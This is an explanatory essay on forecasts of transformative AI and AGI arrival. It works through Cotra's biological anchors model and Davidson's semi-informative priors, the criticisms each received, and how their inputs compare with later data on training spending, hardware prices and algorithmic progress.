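Cotra's own median is 3 × 10³⁴, about a seventh of this figure, because she drew each input from a wide distribution instead of using one rounded value. That difference is small compared with the range of her overall estimate of training computation, which spans about 22 orders of magnitude. The medians for the short and long horizons are so far apart because the short horizon has a midpoint of 32 seconds and the long one has a midpoint of about a year.

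Cotra called horizon length her biggest source of uncertainty. A long horizon might be necessary because a transformative model would probably have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do. Evolution selected for that ability over generations that lasted months or years. Researchers might need similarly long trials to tell which of two models learns more efficiently.

But there are several ways around this. People can reward a model for steps that look promising, without waiting for the final outcome. A model can also learn the short steps in a long piece of reasoning separately. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones. OpenAI's system for the game Dota was trained with a horizon of about two minutes and learned to beat professional players, although a match takes about 20 minutes.

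A toy calculation in the draft shows how much the average horizon depends on the mix of short and long skills in the training data. Suppose a share q of the data goes to skills that take about a second, the same share of the remainder to skills that take about ten seconds, and so on up to about 32 years. Nobody in 2020 could say whether q was closer to 0.8, which gives an average horizon of 15 minutes, or to 0.2, which gives 4.4 years, more than 100,000 times as long.

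### How did Cotra choose the weights?

Cotra worked down from the largest anchor. She thought there was a 90% chance that 2020 methods would need no more computation than evolution used, and an 80% chance that they would need no more than the long-horizon amount. She thought a chance as low as a third was also defensible for the long-horizon amount, but not much lower. She then divided the 80% among the other five anchors and gave the most to the medium horizon, because tricks like those above could plausibly cut a horizon of months to hours or days.

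She told Filan that these judgments were the most subjective part of the exercise. Nearly all the criticism she had received by 2021 was about them. Some people thought the lifetime anchor would prove right, and others thought nothing would work with less computation than evolution used.

### From computation to a year

The medium-horizon anchor has the most weight, so it is the best example. Cotra's central settings for affordability start in 2025, when a dollar buys 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP and the most expensive training run costs $1 billion. The price of computation then halves every two and a half years. Spending doubles every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output, which grows by 3% a year. If US output was $21 trillion in 2020, that ceiling is about $430 billion in 2044.

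The required computation starts at 3 × 10³⁴ FLOP in 2020 and halves every two years until it has fallen 1,000-fold.

| Year | FLOP per dollar | Largest training run | Affordable FLOP | Required FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | $1 billion | 4.0 × 10²⁶ | 5.3 × 10³³ |
| 2030 | 1.6 × 10¹⁸ | $5.7 billion | 9.1 × 10²⁷ | 9.4 × 10³² |
| 2035 | 6.4 × 10¹⁸ | $32 billion | 2.0 × 10²⁹ | 1.7 × 10³² |
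| 2040 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | $181 billion | 4.6 × 10³⁰ | 3.0 × 10³¹ |
| 2044 | 7.8 × 10¹⁹ | $427 billion | 3.3 × 10³¹ | 3.0 × 10³¹ |

The amount of computation a developer can afford overtakes the requirement in 2044. With 2020 methods, the requirement is about 75 million times what a developer can afford in 2025. By 2044, better algorithms have cut the requirement 1,000-fold, spending has risen about 430-fold, and a dollar buys about 190 times as much computation. Without any algorithmic progress, the affordable amount would not overtake the requirement until 2067.

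The limit on algorithmic progress matters as much as its speed. In this simplified version, progress runs at full speed until it reaches the limit of a 1,000-fold saving, which happens by 2040. Doubling the speed would therefore not change the crossing year, but doubling it and removing the limit would move the crossing to 2037.

### How the weights lead to 2050

The same arithmetic gives a crossing year for every anchor, from 2028 for the lifetime anchor to 2078 for the evolution anchor. These years use each anchor's median estimate, but the range around each median is wide, so a developer might be able to afford enough compute much earlier or much later.

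In 2050, the largest training run in the calculation buys about 2 × 10³² FLOP. To see what chance this gives overall, suppose that each anchor's requirement follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of four orders of magnitude. That spread is invented, and Cotra's distributions have less regular shapes. The results are:

| Anchor | Median crossing | Chance that the 2050 amount is enough | Weight | Contribution |
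|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 2028 | 94% | 5% | 4.7% |
| Short horizon | 2036 | 80% | 20% | 16.0% |
| Genome | 2043 | 68% | 10% | 6.8% |
| Medium horizon | 2044 | 58% | 30% | 17.4% |
| Long horizon | 2063 | 34% | 15% | 5.1% |
| Evolution | 2078 | 15% | 10% | 1.5% |
| None | never | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Total | | | 100% | 51.5% |

The total reaches 50% in about 2049, three years before Cotra's figure. In her full model, the chance of transformative AI is about 8% before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The overall median is later than 2044, the year the medium-horizon estimate reaches 50%, partly because "none" has a 10% weight and Cotra treated it as meaning no transformative AI this century.

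The median depends little on the weights because the high and low anchors roughly cancel out. Cotra tried giving equal weight to all six anchors, then to only the three neural network anchors, and found that neither changed the median much. In the simplified version, the chance by 2050 is 52% whether the 90% is split equally among all six anchors or among only the neural network anchors.

Equal weights would triple the share of the lifetime anchor, the only one with a median crossing before 2035. Cotra accepted that they would make the chance of arrival within five or ten years quite different. She also said that she had most confidence in the median, while Open Philanthropy cared more about the chance that AI would arrive soon. That chance is the less reliable number, but a funder needs it to choose between quick and slow projects.

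### What did Cotra warn readers about?

The draft opens with a notice that it was a work in progress and did not represent Open Philanthropy's institutional view. Cotra made it public to collect feedback and asked people not to share its main charts on social media. Open Philanthropy called the report "informal", but it was well over 150 pages long, and a 2022 Astral Codex Ten post said the word hardly fit a document likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

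Cotra's most important warning was that, of the model's four main parts, she had "spent the least time" on algorithmic progress. In the worked example, algorithmic progress closes more of the gap than either spending or hardware.

Cotra relied mainly on a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown about image recognition. They retrained leading systems from 2012 to 2019 until each matched the 2012 system, and measured the computation each needed. That amount had fallen 44-fold by 2019, halving about every 16 months. An older study of six fields by Katja Grace, which Cotra had not examined in detail, seemed to imply halving times of 13 to 36 months.

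Cotra nevertheless used two to three and a half years. Many researchers work directly on improving results on a clear test of image recognition, but nobody could do that for a transformative model that did not yet exist. Progress might also require separate advances in vision, language and movement. She said there was "massive room for judgment" in this adjustment and expected many readers to change it. Her reasons were sensible, but they were guesses about an important number, which later proved to be the model's biggest error.

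Being able to afford a training run is also different from having transformative AI. Cotra thought her model's probability was too high for the near future, when regulation or a shortage of training data might hold developers back, and too low for later decades, because researchers would probably have found other routes by then. Her own distribution was therefore a little wider than the model's. She told Filan that her uncertainty ranged from about 10 years to 80.

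### Can a brain tell us what AI needs?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected the whole approach, arguing that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that the amount one needs is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. With a better understanding of intelligence, people might build an AI system with much less computation than a brain uses, but if they lacked some crucial idea, they might fail with any amount. Astral Codex Ten compares this to airplanes, which engineers could build in 1920 but not in 1900.

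Yudkowsky also pointed to the record of such forecasts. The Astral Codex Ten scene wiki's *Bio Anchors* entry includes Scott Alexander's paraphrase of the dispute. In it, Open Philanthropy's side says the same method would have pointed to about 2050 in earlier years too. Yudkowsky's side answers, "It's never worked. It's never going to work," and predicts that two years before the end of the world, someone will publish another biological estimate that puts AGI 30 years away.

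Open Philanthropy's point is a fair answer to the criticism that such dates keep moving later. If the method gives 2050 whether someone applies it in 2000 or 2020, it isn't just adding 30 years to the present, though it could still be wrong both times.

Karnofsky argued in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* that most of Yudkowsky's critique attacked assumptions Cotra had explicitly not made. She had not predicted that developers would build transformative AI by training one enormous model, and she had not treated the date when they could afford to do so as her full AI timeline. Karnofsky called the method the biggest input to his own timeline apart from his trust in other people's views.

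Karnofsky had already defended the method to skeptics before Yudkowsky's critique appeared. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific weaknesses people had raised but still found the method useful. The evolution anchor, for example, is based on the computation needed to repeat the work of evolution. Someone who relies on it alone, distrusting every anchor that requires less computation, still gets about a 50% chance of transformative AI this century. That is striking compared with the assumption that such AI must be hundreds of years away.

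The defense works much better for late dates than for early ones. Yudkowsky expected researchers to keep looking for better methods, so if existing ones would take until the 2050s, somebody would probably find a shortcut first. A calculation of when brute force becomes affordable can't rule that out, and Cotra also thought other routes would probably turn up in later decades. Yudkowsky's argument is therefore a good reason not to treat 2050 as the most likely date, though it gives little reason to ignore the calculation altogether.

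Alexander gave a more practical answer to the complaint that the anchors were arbitrary, pointing out that the forecast barely changes if the only anchor kept is a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. This holds in the simplified version too, where the medium-horizon anchor alone gives 52% by 2050 if "none" keeps its 10%. His answer works for people who doubt the more exotic anchors, but not for those who think brain size is irrelevant, since every anchor uses it.

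### Is the forecast just Moore's law?

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the model was an elaborate way of assuming that Moore's law would continue, meaning that computing would keep getting cheaper at a steady rate. If it does, computing eventually becomes cheap enough for anything, even a simulation of evolution.

Alexander never fully understood this objection. The forecast does assume that hardware will keep improving, just as it assumes that no meteor will hit the Earth, but anyone who accepts those assumptions still has to work out when enough computation will become affordable.

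The date depends heavily on Moore's law, but also on rising spending and better algorithms. In the worked example, cheaper hardware contributes a factor of 190 out of about 80 million, less than either spending or algorithms. But if hardware prices stopped falling in 2025, the medium-horizon median would not become affordable this century, because even 1% of US output could not buy enough computation. Only the lifetime and short-horizon medians would become affordable, and together they account for 25% of the weight.

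Nostalgebraist also made a less obvious but more important criticism, that Cotra had "spent time on the wrong things". She was admirably open about how little time she spent on algorithmic progress. But the report multiplies its estimates together, so a long treatment of nematodes and genomes cannot make up for a weak estimate of another factor.

### Would training find such a model at all?

Enough computation helps only if developers know which programs to search. Human brains evolved as genomes mutated and the ones that aided survival spread, in a world that already contained chemistry and other animals. To repeat this with computers, someone would have to specify a set of possible programs that includes a generally intelligent one and that a training method can search efficiently. Nobody knows how to do this. The neural networks of the early 2020s might be such a set, but they might stop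 improving well before becoming transformative, however large developers make them.

This directly challenges the claim that evolution gives an upper limit. Cotra answered that simple training methods had already produced a wide range of useful abilities, and that AI systems had learned to recognize objects and control movement with vastly less computation than evolution used to produce the same skills. Where they still failed, as in learning new skills quickly, they might have been too small. By her estimates, the networks of 2020 should have been somewhat more capable than bees and much less capable than mice, and that didn't seem obviously wrong.

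She put the chance that even the evolution anchor would fall short at 10%. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would justify 50%. In the simplified version, raising the chance from 10% to 25% moves the median from about 2049 to about 2059. At 50%, the median would not fall within this century. Someone who finds the search problem convincing can therefore reject the date near 2050 without disputing any of the numbers about brains.

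A narrower objection is that the evolution anchor counts the computation in animals' brains but not the computation needed to simulate the world around them. One respondent in *A concern about the evolutionary anchor* suggested that clever shortcuts might cut the computation for the simulation by a factor of a million. An AI system could perhaps also learn from an enormous number of simple games, without detailed physics. The respondent thought the objection hardly affected Cotra's conclusion, because developers would never get near the evolution anchor. That seems right for anyone who thinks an anchor requiring less computation will work, but it doesn't answer the objection to using the evolution anchor as an upper limit.

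### Could the same model give a different date?

Cotra published her spreadsheet so that readers could enter their own numbers, and their results varied a lot. At least one reader went through it parameter by parameter and got a median of about 2030. People may choose inputs that give the date they already believe. This reader said that working with the model had changed their belief, but even the person involved can't easily tell whether the belief or the inputs came first.

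*XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* offers a cleaner test because it uses forecasts of hardware prices, spending and algorithmic progress that superforecasters had made in a tournament. They expected the most expensive training run to cost about $35 million in the mid-2020s, against Cotra's $1 billion, and spending to double every 8.4 years. They also expected faster algorithmic progress than Cotra did, with the compute needed for a given result halving every 1.6 years. Keeping her anchors and their weights but using the superforecasters' inputs lowers the chance of transformative AI by 2050 from about 46% to 20%. Their spending forecast turned out to be far too low, but nobody could have known in 2020 which inputs to trust.

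Hobbhahn (2022), in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, changed the inputs in the other direction and thought transformative AI most likely to arrive between 2025 and 2040. Hobbhahn also found a flaw in how the model handles uncertainty. Cotra gave the required computation a very wide distribution, but entered the speed of algorithmic progress and the fall in hardware prices as single values. Small errors in those rates compound every year. If the price of computation halves every two years instead of every two and a half, a dollar buys nearly four times as much computation by 2044 as it would at the slower rate, and almost six times as much by 2050. Because the model leaves out uncertainty about these rates, it gives too little probability to both very early and very late dates.

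## How did semi-informative priors put odds on AGI from its history alone?

Tom Davidson's model treats each year of AI research as an attempt at AGI that could have succeeded, then estimates the chance that later attempts will succeed, given that all the earlier ones failed. His central estimates are an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and 20% by 2100. The median date is therefore after 2100, compared with about 2050 in the biological anchors report.

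Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field. Each year this person hears how many people work on AI, how much computation they use, and that nobody has built AGI yet. They learn nothing else about what AI systems can do. Davidson tries to work out what probability of AGI this person could reasonably assign in 2021.

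A prior is a probability someone holds before looking at particular evidence. Davidson calls this one "semi-informative" because it draws on general knowledge about how technologies develop, but not on what AI research has achieved.

### Laplace's rule and its problem

The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace asked how confident you should be that the sun will rise tomorrow if all you know is that it has risen on each of the last N days. Three sunrises in three days don't justify certainty about a fourth, even though the sun has risen on 100% of the days observed. Laplace's answer was (N + 1) / (N + 2). You get this by treating every possible daily probability as equally likely at the start, then updating on what you see. You get the same answer by pretending you had already seen one day with a sunrise and one without.

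By the end of 2020, AI researchers had failed to build AGI for 64 years. Laplace's rule puts the chance of another failure in the 65th year at 65/66, and the chance of failing in each of the next 16 years at:

65/66 × 66/67 × … × 80/81 = 65/81

That leaves a 16/81 chance of AGI by 2036, or about 20%.

The same rule would have given the Dartmouth researchers a 50% chance of AGI in their first year and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious research projects almost never succeed that quickly. A forecast that starts out that optimistic will still be too optimistic after it is adjusted for 64 years of failure.

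The early odds also depend on an arbitrary choice of how long each attempt lasts, because the rule gives the first attempt a 50% chance of success however short it is. If each attempt lasts two years instead of one, the chance of success in the first decade falls to 83%, and if it lasts a month, the chance rises to 99%.

### Davidson's repairs

Davidson kept the structure of Laplace's rule and made its hidden assumptions adjustable.

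| Input | Meaning | Laplace's rule | Davidson's basic version |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-trial probability, f | Chance that the first attempt succeeds | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial | What counts as one attempt | A calendar year | A calendar year |
| Virtual successes | How firmly to hold the starting estimate | 1 | 1 |

Virtual successes are imaginary successes added to the record before counting begins. Suppose f is 1/100 and 100 years of failure follow. With one virtual success, the estimated chance for the next year falls to 1/200. With ten, it falls only to 1/110, and with 0.1, it falls to 1/1,100. Davidson found the last two updates unreasonable and preferred to use between 0.5 and 1 virtual successes.

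With one virtual success, the chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is 1 / (n + 1/f). Multiplying the chances of failure over m further trials cancels nearly all the terms, which leaves:

chance of success within m more trials = m / (n + m + 1/f − 1)

For the 16 years after 2020, n is 64, m is 16 and 1/f is 300:

16 / (64 + 16 + 300 − 1) = 16/379 = 4.2%

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* uses a first-trial probability of 1/300, which results in a 4% chance of AGI by 2036. The same first-trial probability implies a 25% chance of AGI within the first century of research and a 50% chance within 299 years, or by 2255. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) mistakenly gives the first-trial probability as 4%.

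The 64 years of failure make little difference to this estimate. Setting n to zero gives 16/315, so someone in 1956 with the same f would have put the chance of AGI in the following 16 years at 5.1%. Failure since then lowers the figure only to 4.2%, because someone who expects to wait centuries learns little from the first 64 years. Failure matters much more to someone who starts with a high f. After 64 years of it, the formula can't give more than 20% by 2036, however high f is.

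### Where does 1/300 come from?

The first-trial probability affects the answer more than any other input. Davidson estimated it from four groups of comparable cases, known as reference classes.

| Comparison | Implied f | Davidson's view of its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Above 1/3,000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most informative |
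| Transformative technologies that fields were trying to build in 2020 | Below 1/100, perhaps below 1/300 | Weakly informative |
| Inventions that transformed work and society | Below 1/130 | Somewhat informative |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | About 1/170 | Least informative |

Davidson listed 11 successful research efforts to develop ambitious technologies, which took a median of 75 years. Because the list leaves out failed projects, he lowered his estimate to a 25% chance of success within a century, which implies a 1/300 chance in the first year.

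As a check on the method, Davidson supposed that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and expected fewer than 0.5 arrivals in the next decade. If all ten had a record like AI's, the formula would predict 0.58 arrivals in that decade with an f of 1/100, and 0.27 with an f of 1/300.

The data on mathematical conjectures, from AI Impacts, were the best of the four, but Davidson doubted that proving a theorem is much like building AGI.

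Davidson settled on a range for f from 1/1,000 to 1/100. He called all the arguments fairly weak and said that a reasonable person could differ by a factor of three in either direction, perhaps more. A factor of three moves the 4.2% to 1.6% or 8.9%. He also chose these classes because they gave him a number, not because they were the most relevant ones available. Reviewers suggested others, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and the long gap between Babbage's designs and working computers. These seem likely to give a lower f, but Davidson did not estimate f from them.

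He also did not test the method on the past, though he wanted to see how well it would have predicted the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important. Without such a test, nobody can say whether events that the method rates at 8% happen about 8% of the time.

#### Did hindsight affect the estimate?

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, defended Laplace's rule in comments on Davidson's *Report on Semi-informative Priors for AI timelines (Open Philanthropy)* (2021). Sempere pointed out that the Dartmouth researchers really were very optimistic. If you rule out AGI before 2028, Laplace's rule gives about 10% by 2036, well within Davidson's range. Sempere also suspected that Davidson was counting the same evidence twice, by lowering f because AGI is "highly ambitious" and then updating on 65 years of failure, since we know AGI is highly ambitious partly because of those 65 years.

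Davidson replied that AGI would have looked ambitious in 1956 anyway, since it would automate nearly all labor. This seems right, as the Dartmouth proposal promised only a significant advance on one or more problems in a summer, much less than AGI. But Davidson accepted that knowing about the failure might have influenced his range for f, making it too conservative.

Tom Davidson's best argument against Laplace's rule is that, if AGI might be impossible to build, the rule's early optimism leads to too much pessimism later. Suppose that in 1956 you gave impossibility a 20% chance and Laplace's rule the other 80%. Under the rule, AGI was very likely by 2020, so its absence would push your belief that AGI is impossible above 90%, and your chance of AGI by 2036 would fall below 2%. If f, the chance of success on the first trial, is 1/100 instead of Laplace's 1/2, your belief in impossibility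 rises only to 29%, and your chance of AGI by 2036 is 6.3%.

### When did the attempts begin?

The start date has little effect on the estimate. With f at 1/300, starting the count in 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a brain's became affordable, raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 4.8%. Starting in 1945 lowers it to 4.1%.

If the count starts in 5000 BC, on the view that people have been trying to automate work since civilization began, the chance depends on how the years are weighted. Weighting them equally lowers it to 0.22%, but treats a year in the Bronze Age as equal to a year of modern research. Davidson instead weighted them by technological progress, using growth in French income per person as a rough measure. The seven thousand years before 1956 then count as only 139 modern years, and the chance is 3.1%.

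A later start date raises the chance of AGI more when f is high, because the early failures then lower it more. With f at 1/50, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance from 12% to 19%.

### Counting researchers and computation

A calendar year is a crude measure of effort, since far more people worked on AI in 2020 than in 1960. Davidson therefore tried a version in which a trial is a 1% increase in the total years of work researchers have put into AI. He set the chance per trial so that a field growing by 4.3% a year, the average for American research between 1930 and 2014, would get the same forecast as before.

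AI has grown faster than that. The number of peer-reviewed papers rose by about 11% a year over two decades, so each year of AI research contains about as many trials as two and a half years in a typical field. The 64 years of failure then count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40:

40 / (159 + 40 + 299) = 8.0%

Davidson's more exact figure is 7.9%. Faster growth also adds failures to the record, but with 299 already in the formula, they matter less than the extra attempts.

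In the third version, a trial is a 1% increase in the computation used in the largest training run so far. Davidson made a rough estimate of how much computation research is worth, using the image-recognition study that Cotra also used. The study found that the computation needed fell 44-fold, or about five and a half halvings, while total research effort roughly doubled, so he treated one doubling of research as equivalent to five doublings of computation. The largest run in 2020, for GPT-3, had cost about $4.6 million. In this version, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 7% if the largest run by then costs $100 million and 13% if it costs $100 billion.

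Davidson averaged these results with three others that used biological quantities, such as the computation in a human lifetime or in evolution, and reached 15%. He conceded that this departed somewhat from the spirit of the report. It also makes the report less independent of Cotra's, because he used her draft for the computation in evolution and for future prices and spending. Without the biological versions, the computation figure would be about 10%, and a simple average across calendar years, researchers and computation would fall only from 9% to about 7%.

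Davidson's final estimates combine the three kinds of trial with some chance that AGI is impossible. He chose the starting weights by intuition, then adjusted them according to the probability of AGI by 2020 under each version.

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| f, per calendar year | 1/1,000 | 1/300 | 1/100 |
| Weight on calendar years | 50% | 30% | 10% |
| Weight on researchers | 30% | 30% | 40% |
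| Weight on computation | 0% | 30% | 40% |
| Weight on AGI being impossible | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| **AGI by 2036** | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| **AGI by 2100** | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The high estimate also puts most of its weight on start dates around 2000 or later.

With this many choices, readers can't easily see which ones produce the answer. The economist Robin Hanson, who reviewed a draft, began *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020) by complaining about mathematical papers that scatter their key assumptions throughout the text. The published report lists its main inputs in a table near the beginning and links to an online tool where readers can enter their own.

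Epoch AI reads the central forecast as about 6% by 2030 and 11% by 2050. The curve flattens after 2036 largely because Davidson assumed growth would slow. In his central case, the number of researchers grows by about 4% a year after 2036 instead of 11%, and spending on the largest training run reaches $1 billion in 2036 and then stays there. The central projection by Cotra, his colleague, put spending at $1 billion in 2025 and rising after that. The forecast of 20% by 2100 therefore depends heavily on spending assumptions that Cotra did not share.

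### Are the trials independent?

The model assumes that every trial has the same unknown chance of success, which doesn't rise as researchers learn more. Each failure is evidence that the chance is low, so the model, taken literally, gives 1957 better odds of producing AGI than any year since.

One critic, in the discussion of *grokking semi informative priors over ai timelines*, called any conclusion from such a model worthless. The critic argued that the earliest attempts at an invention have essentially no chance of success, but that success becomes nearly inevitable once the prerequisites are in place. Thousands of inventors in ancient Greece, for example, could have worked for centuries without producing an electric light bulb. The critic also thought that AGI research has no clear-cut first trial, so a probability of success on that trial is meaningless.

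Another participant answered that Edison found a working filament by brute force, trying thousands of plant materials, each with a similar chance of success. But as the critic pointed out, Edison's search was only the last part of a much longer effort, since others had already been making incandescent bulbs for decades.

The critic is right about light bulbs, but the objection to the first trial is probably weaker than it looks. The number f is a convenient way to write down a belief about how long the whole effort will take, so it doesn't have to describe an actual event in 1956. "25% within a century" expresses the same belief without mentioning a first trial.

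The objection to constant odds is more serious. Davidson tested it with a version in which AGI requires several separate achievements, which makes early success very unlikely. He kept the chance of AGI within the first century at 25%, so the probability removed from the 1950s and 1960s moves to later years. The chance by 2036 therefore rises from 4.2% to 5.4% with two required achievements, and to 6.9% with a hundred.

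However, this result assumes that you have no idea how many of the achievements are still missing. If you knew that three independent ones remained, and that researchers had been trying for each since 1956, even Laplace's generous rule would give each a 20% chance by 2036, and all three together a 0.8% chance. If you knew that only an easy one was left, the chance could be far above 8%. Constant odds are a tolerable simplification for the person in isolation, but someone who can look at AI systems has information that could raise or lower the answer a lot.

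### Is it a virtue to ignore visible progress?

There is a decent case for ignoring the state of current AI systems at first. People who look at the same systems disagree enormously about how far they are from AGI, and it is easy to pick whichever measure of progress fits a date you already believe. The history of other technologies gives a starting point that doesn't depend on these judgments, and Davidson described the report in this way. If your starting point is 5%, he suggested, you can then ask whether the other evidence points higher, lower or in no clear direction.

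Davidson noted that the AI systems of 2021 could not run a company or do scientific research, which made AGI in the next few years less likely than his model implied. Assuming no AGI by the end of 2025 lowers his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 from 8% to 4.6%. But he also noted that surveys of researchers and Cotra's report gave higher probabilities for the coming decades.

Suppose, to invent an example, you think that the progress visible in 2021 was five times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2036 as it is if AGI won't. You should then move from 8% to 30%, but if you had started at 1%, you should move only to 5%. If the evidence is strong enough, people with different starting points will end up in nearly the same place, and a long report on the starting point will have little value. Davidson accepted that the framework is not useful when better evidence is available, such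 as a steady trend toward a measurable goal.

Another weakness of ignoring what AI systems can do is that the forecast hardly depends on what "AGI" means. Davidson would probably have made the same judgments about reference classes for a slightly easier or harder milestone. This matters because the dates in expert surveys depend heavily on the definition. The model is best read as a forecast for something roughly as ambitious as AGI.

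### What could a funder do with an 8% chance?

Davidson chose 2036 so that readers could compare his result with Karnofsky's 2016 estimate of at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by that year. Davidson's central estimate of 8% is a little lower, and it is for AGI, which is not quite the same milestone, so the report did not confirm Karnofsky's figure. But it did show that someone could get close to that figure without knowing anything about recent AI research.

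For a funder, the report's most useful result is that decades of failed promises from AI researchers don't by themselves make AGI very unlikely to arrive soon, although people often argue that they do. In the calendar-year version, the chance of AGI by 2036 falls below 1% only if f is less than about 1/1,500. Someone choosing an f that low in 1956 would have thought AGI would more likely than not take more than 1,500 years, and it is hard to see what would justify that about a goal that a serious scientific field was pursuing. A skeptic could still defend a figure near zero, but would need an argument about what AI systems lack.

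This helps a funder decide whether to work on AI risk at all, though even the high estimate of 18% falls short of the "tens of percent" that Cotra thought would shift a lot of funding. The central forecast gave about a 6% chance of AGI within ten years. In the earlier example, the quick project became the better choice at 17%, so a funder who had read only this report should have backed the slow one.

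## How have the commissioned forecasts held up?

None of the main dates in the commissioned forecasts has passed, so it is too early to say whether they were right, but their inputs are easier to check. By December 2026, Cotra's forecasts of spending and hardware prices looked fairly good, but algorithms had improved much faster than she expected. In a simple calculation, correcting only the rate of algorithmic progress moves her date from the early 2050s to the mid-2030s. In her full model, the date does not move at all without a second correction.

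Much of the evidence comes from two reviews. In 2025, John Crox compared the assumptions of a later model by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data on what developers had done. Scott Alexander then applied the comparison to Cotra's report in a February 2026 post for Astral Codex Ten.

### Spending and hardware prices

Cotra expected the most expensive training run to cost $20 million by the end of 2020, $80 million by the end of 2021 and $1 billion by 2025. Epoch estimates that GPT-4 cost about $50 million in 2022 and that GPT-4.5, released in early 2025, cost about $400 million. Her 2025 figure was therefore about 2.5 times too high. That is a good result for a five-year forecast, given that the cost of the largest known run rose almost a hundredfold in that time.

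The superforecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament made their forecasts in the summer of 2022 and did much worse. They expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, which GPT-4 had already passed. Even their most aggressive estimates put the largest run at $70 million in 2025, with costs then taking more than six years to double. ChatGPT had not come out yet, but Microsoft had invested $1 billion in OpenAI three years earlier. The superforecasters' good record on short-range political questions doesn't seem to have helped them much in forecasting training costs.

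Other professional forecasters underestimated how capable AI systems would become. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, one of the researchers Karnofsky had consulted in 2016, commissioned forecasts of scores on four benchmarks. The forecasters expected the best system in June 2022 to score 12.7% on a set of competition mathematics problems, but it scored 50.3%. They overestimated progress on one of the four benchmarks, a test of whether image classifiers can resist deliberate attempts to fool them.

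Cotra assumed that a dollar would buy about 1.3 times as much computation each year, while Epoch's estimates range from 1.35 to 1.6. Cotra and Davidson both ignored the length of training runs. Developers were making runs longer, so physical computation could grow faster than chip spending and prices alone would imply.

Total computation is a more direct check. Cotra's figures implied a largest run of about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Other developers may have used more, but this evidence doesn't suggest that Cotra underestimated computation in the mid-2020s.

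### How much did algorithmic progress matter?

A short calculation shows why a modest-looking error moved the date so far. Alexander describes the distance from GPT-3 to AGI as about twelve orders of magnitude, or from 10²³ FLOP to 10³⁵. Developers can cross it by using more computation or by using it better. Effective compute combines the two by multiplying training computation by the gain from algorithmic progress. If it grows by a factor of g each year, then:

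years needed = 12 ÷ log₁₀(g)

Cotra's long-run annual growth multipliers were about 1.4 for spending, 1.3 for hardware and 1.3 for algorithms, for a combined 2.4. Epoch's were 3.6 for physical computation and 3.0 for algorithms, for a combined 10.7 when calculated from the unrounded figures.

| Rates used | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years needed from 2020 | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra's | 2.4 | 32 | 2052 |
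| Cotra's, with Epoch's physical computation | 4.7 | 18 | 2038 |
| Cotra's, with Epoch's algorithmic progress | 5.5 | 16 | 2036 |
| Epoch's | 10.7 | 12 | 2032 |

At one point Alexander says that Cotra and Davidson expected a 3.6-fold improvement each year. This looks like a mistake, since 3.6 is Epoch's figure for physical computation alone. Growth at that rate would have closed the gap by about 2042, and Davidson's original settings gave about 2.5-fold growth a year.

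Alexander concludes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought Cotra's forecast very close to current ones. The table supports this, but it also shows that faster growth in physical computation has almost as large an effect. Cotra expected spending to rise quickly until 2025 and applied the rate of 1.4 only afterwards, so this second effect depends on whether developers can keep up the faster pace, which nobody knows yet. Crox expected growth to slow by around 2030, when the next training runs would need data centers costing hundreds of billions of dollars.

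The simple calculation also leaves out Cotra's limit on algorithmic progress, a 1,000-fold saving under the medium-horizon anchor. At a threefold gain each year, algorithms would have reached that limit by 2026. In the worked example from the biological anchors section, raising the rate to threefold leaves the crossing year at 2044 if the limit is kept, but moves it to 2033 if the limit is removed. The 2033 date therefore requires Cotra to have been wrong about both the speed of algorithmic progress and its limit.

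### Why did image classifiers mislead?

Cotra drew on a 44-fold reduction in the compute needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, which is about a 1.7-fold reduction each year. She lowered this to between 1.2-fold and 1.4-fold a year for a transformative model.

The simple calculation gives 2044 instead of 2052 with the unadjusted 1.7, and 2036 with 3.0. So about half of the 16-year error came from Cotra's decision to discount the image data, and half from the data themselves.

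Alexander explains the low figure by saying that matching AlexNet was an easy target, for which researchers had already found most of the simple improvements. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) explain it more precisely in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, arguing that some improvements save more computation the larger the model gets. Measuring progress by the computation needed to match a small old system therefore misses most of what those improvements do for a large new one.

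They tested this by training small language models with and without particular innovations. Most changes helped by less than a factor of two, and the combined gain was under tenfold. The big exception was the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which replaced an older design called the LSTM. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating to the larger training runs of 2017 gives about 77 times.

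An earlier study estimated that language model algorithms became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, or about 2.5 times more efficient each year. Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,400-fold gain, approximately. Measured in orders of magnitude, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a later correction to how developers balanced model size against data.

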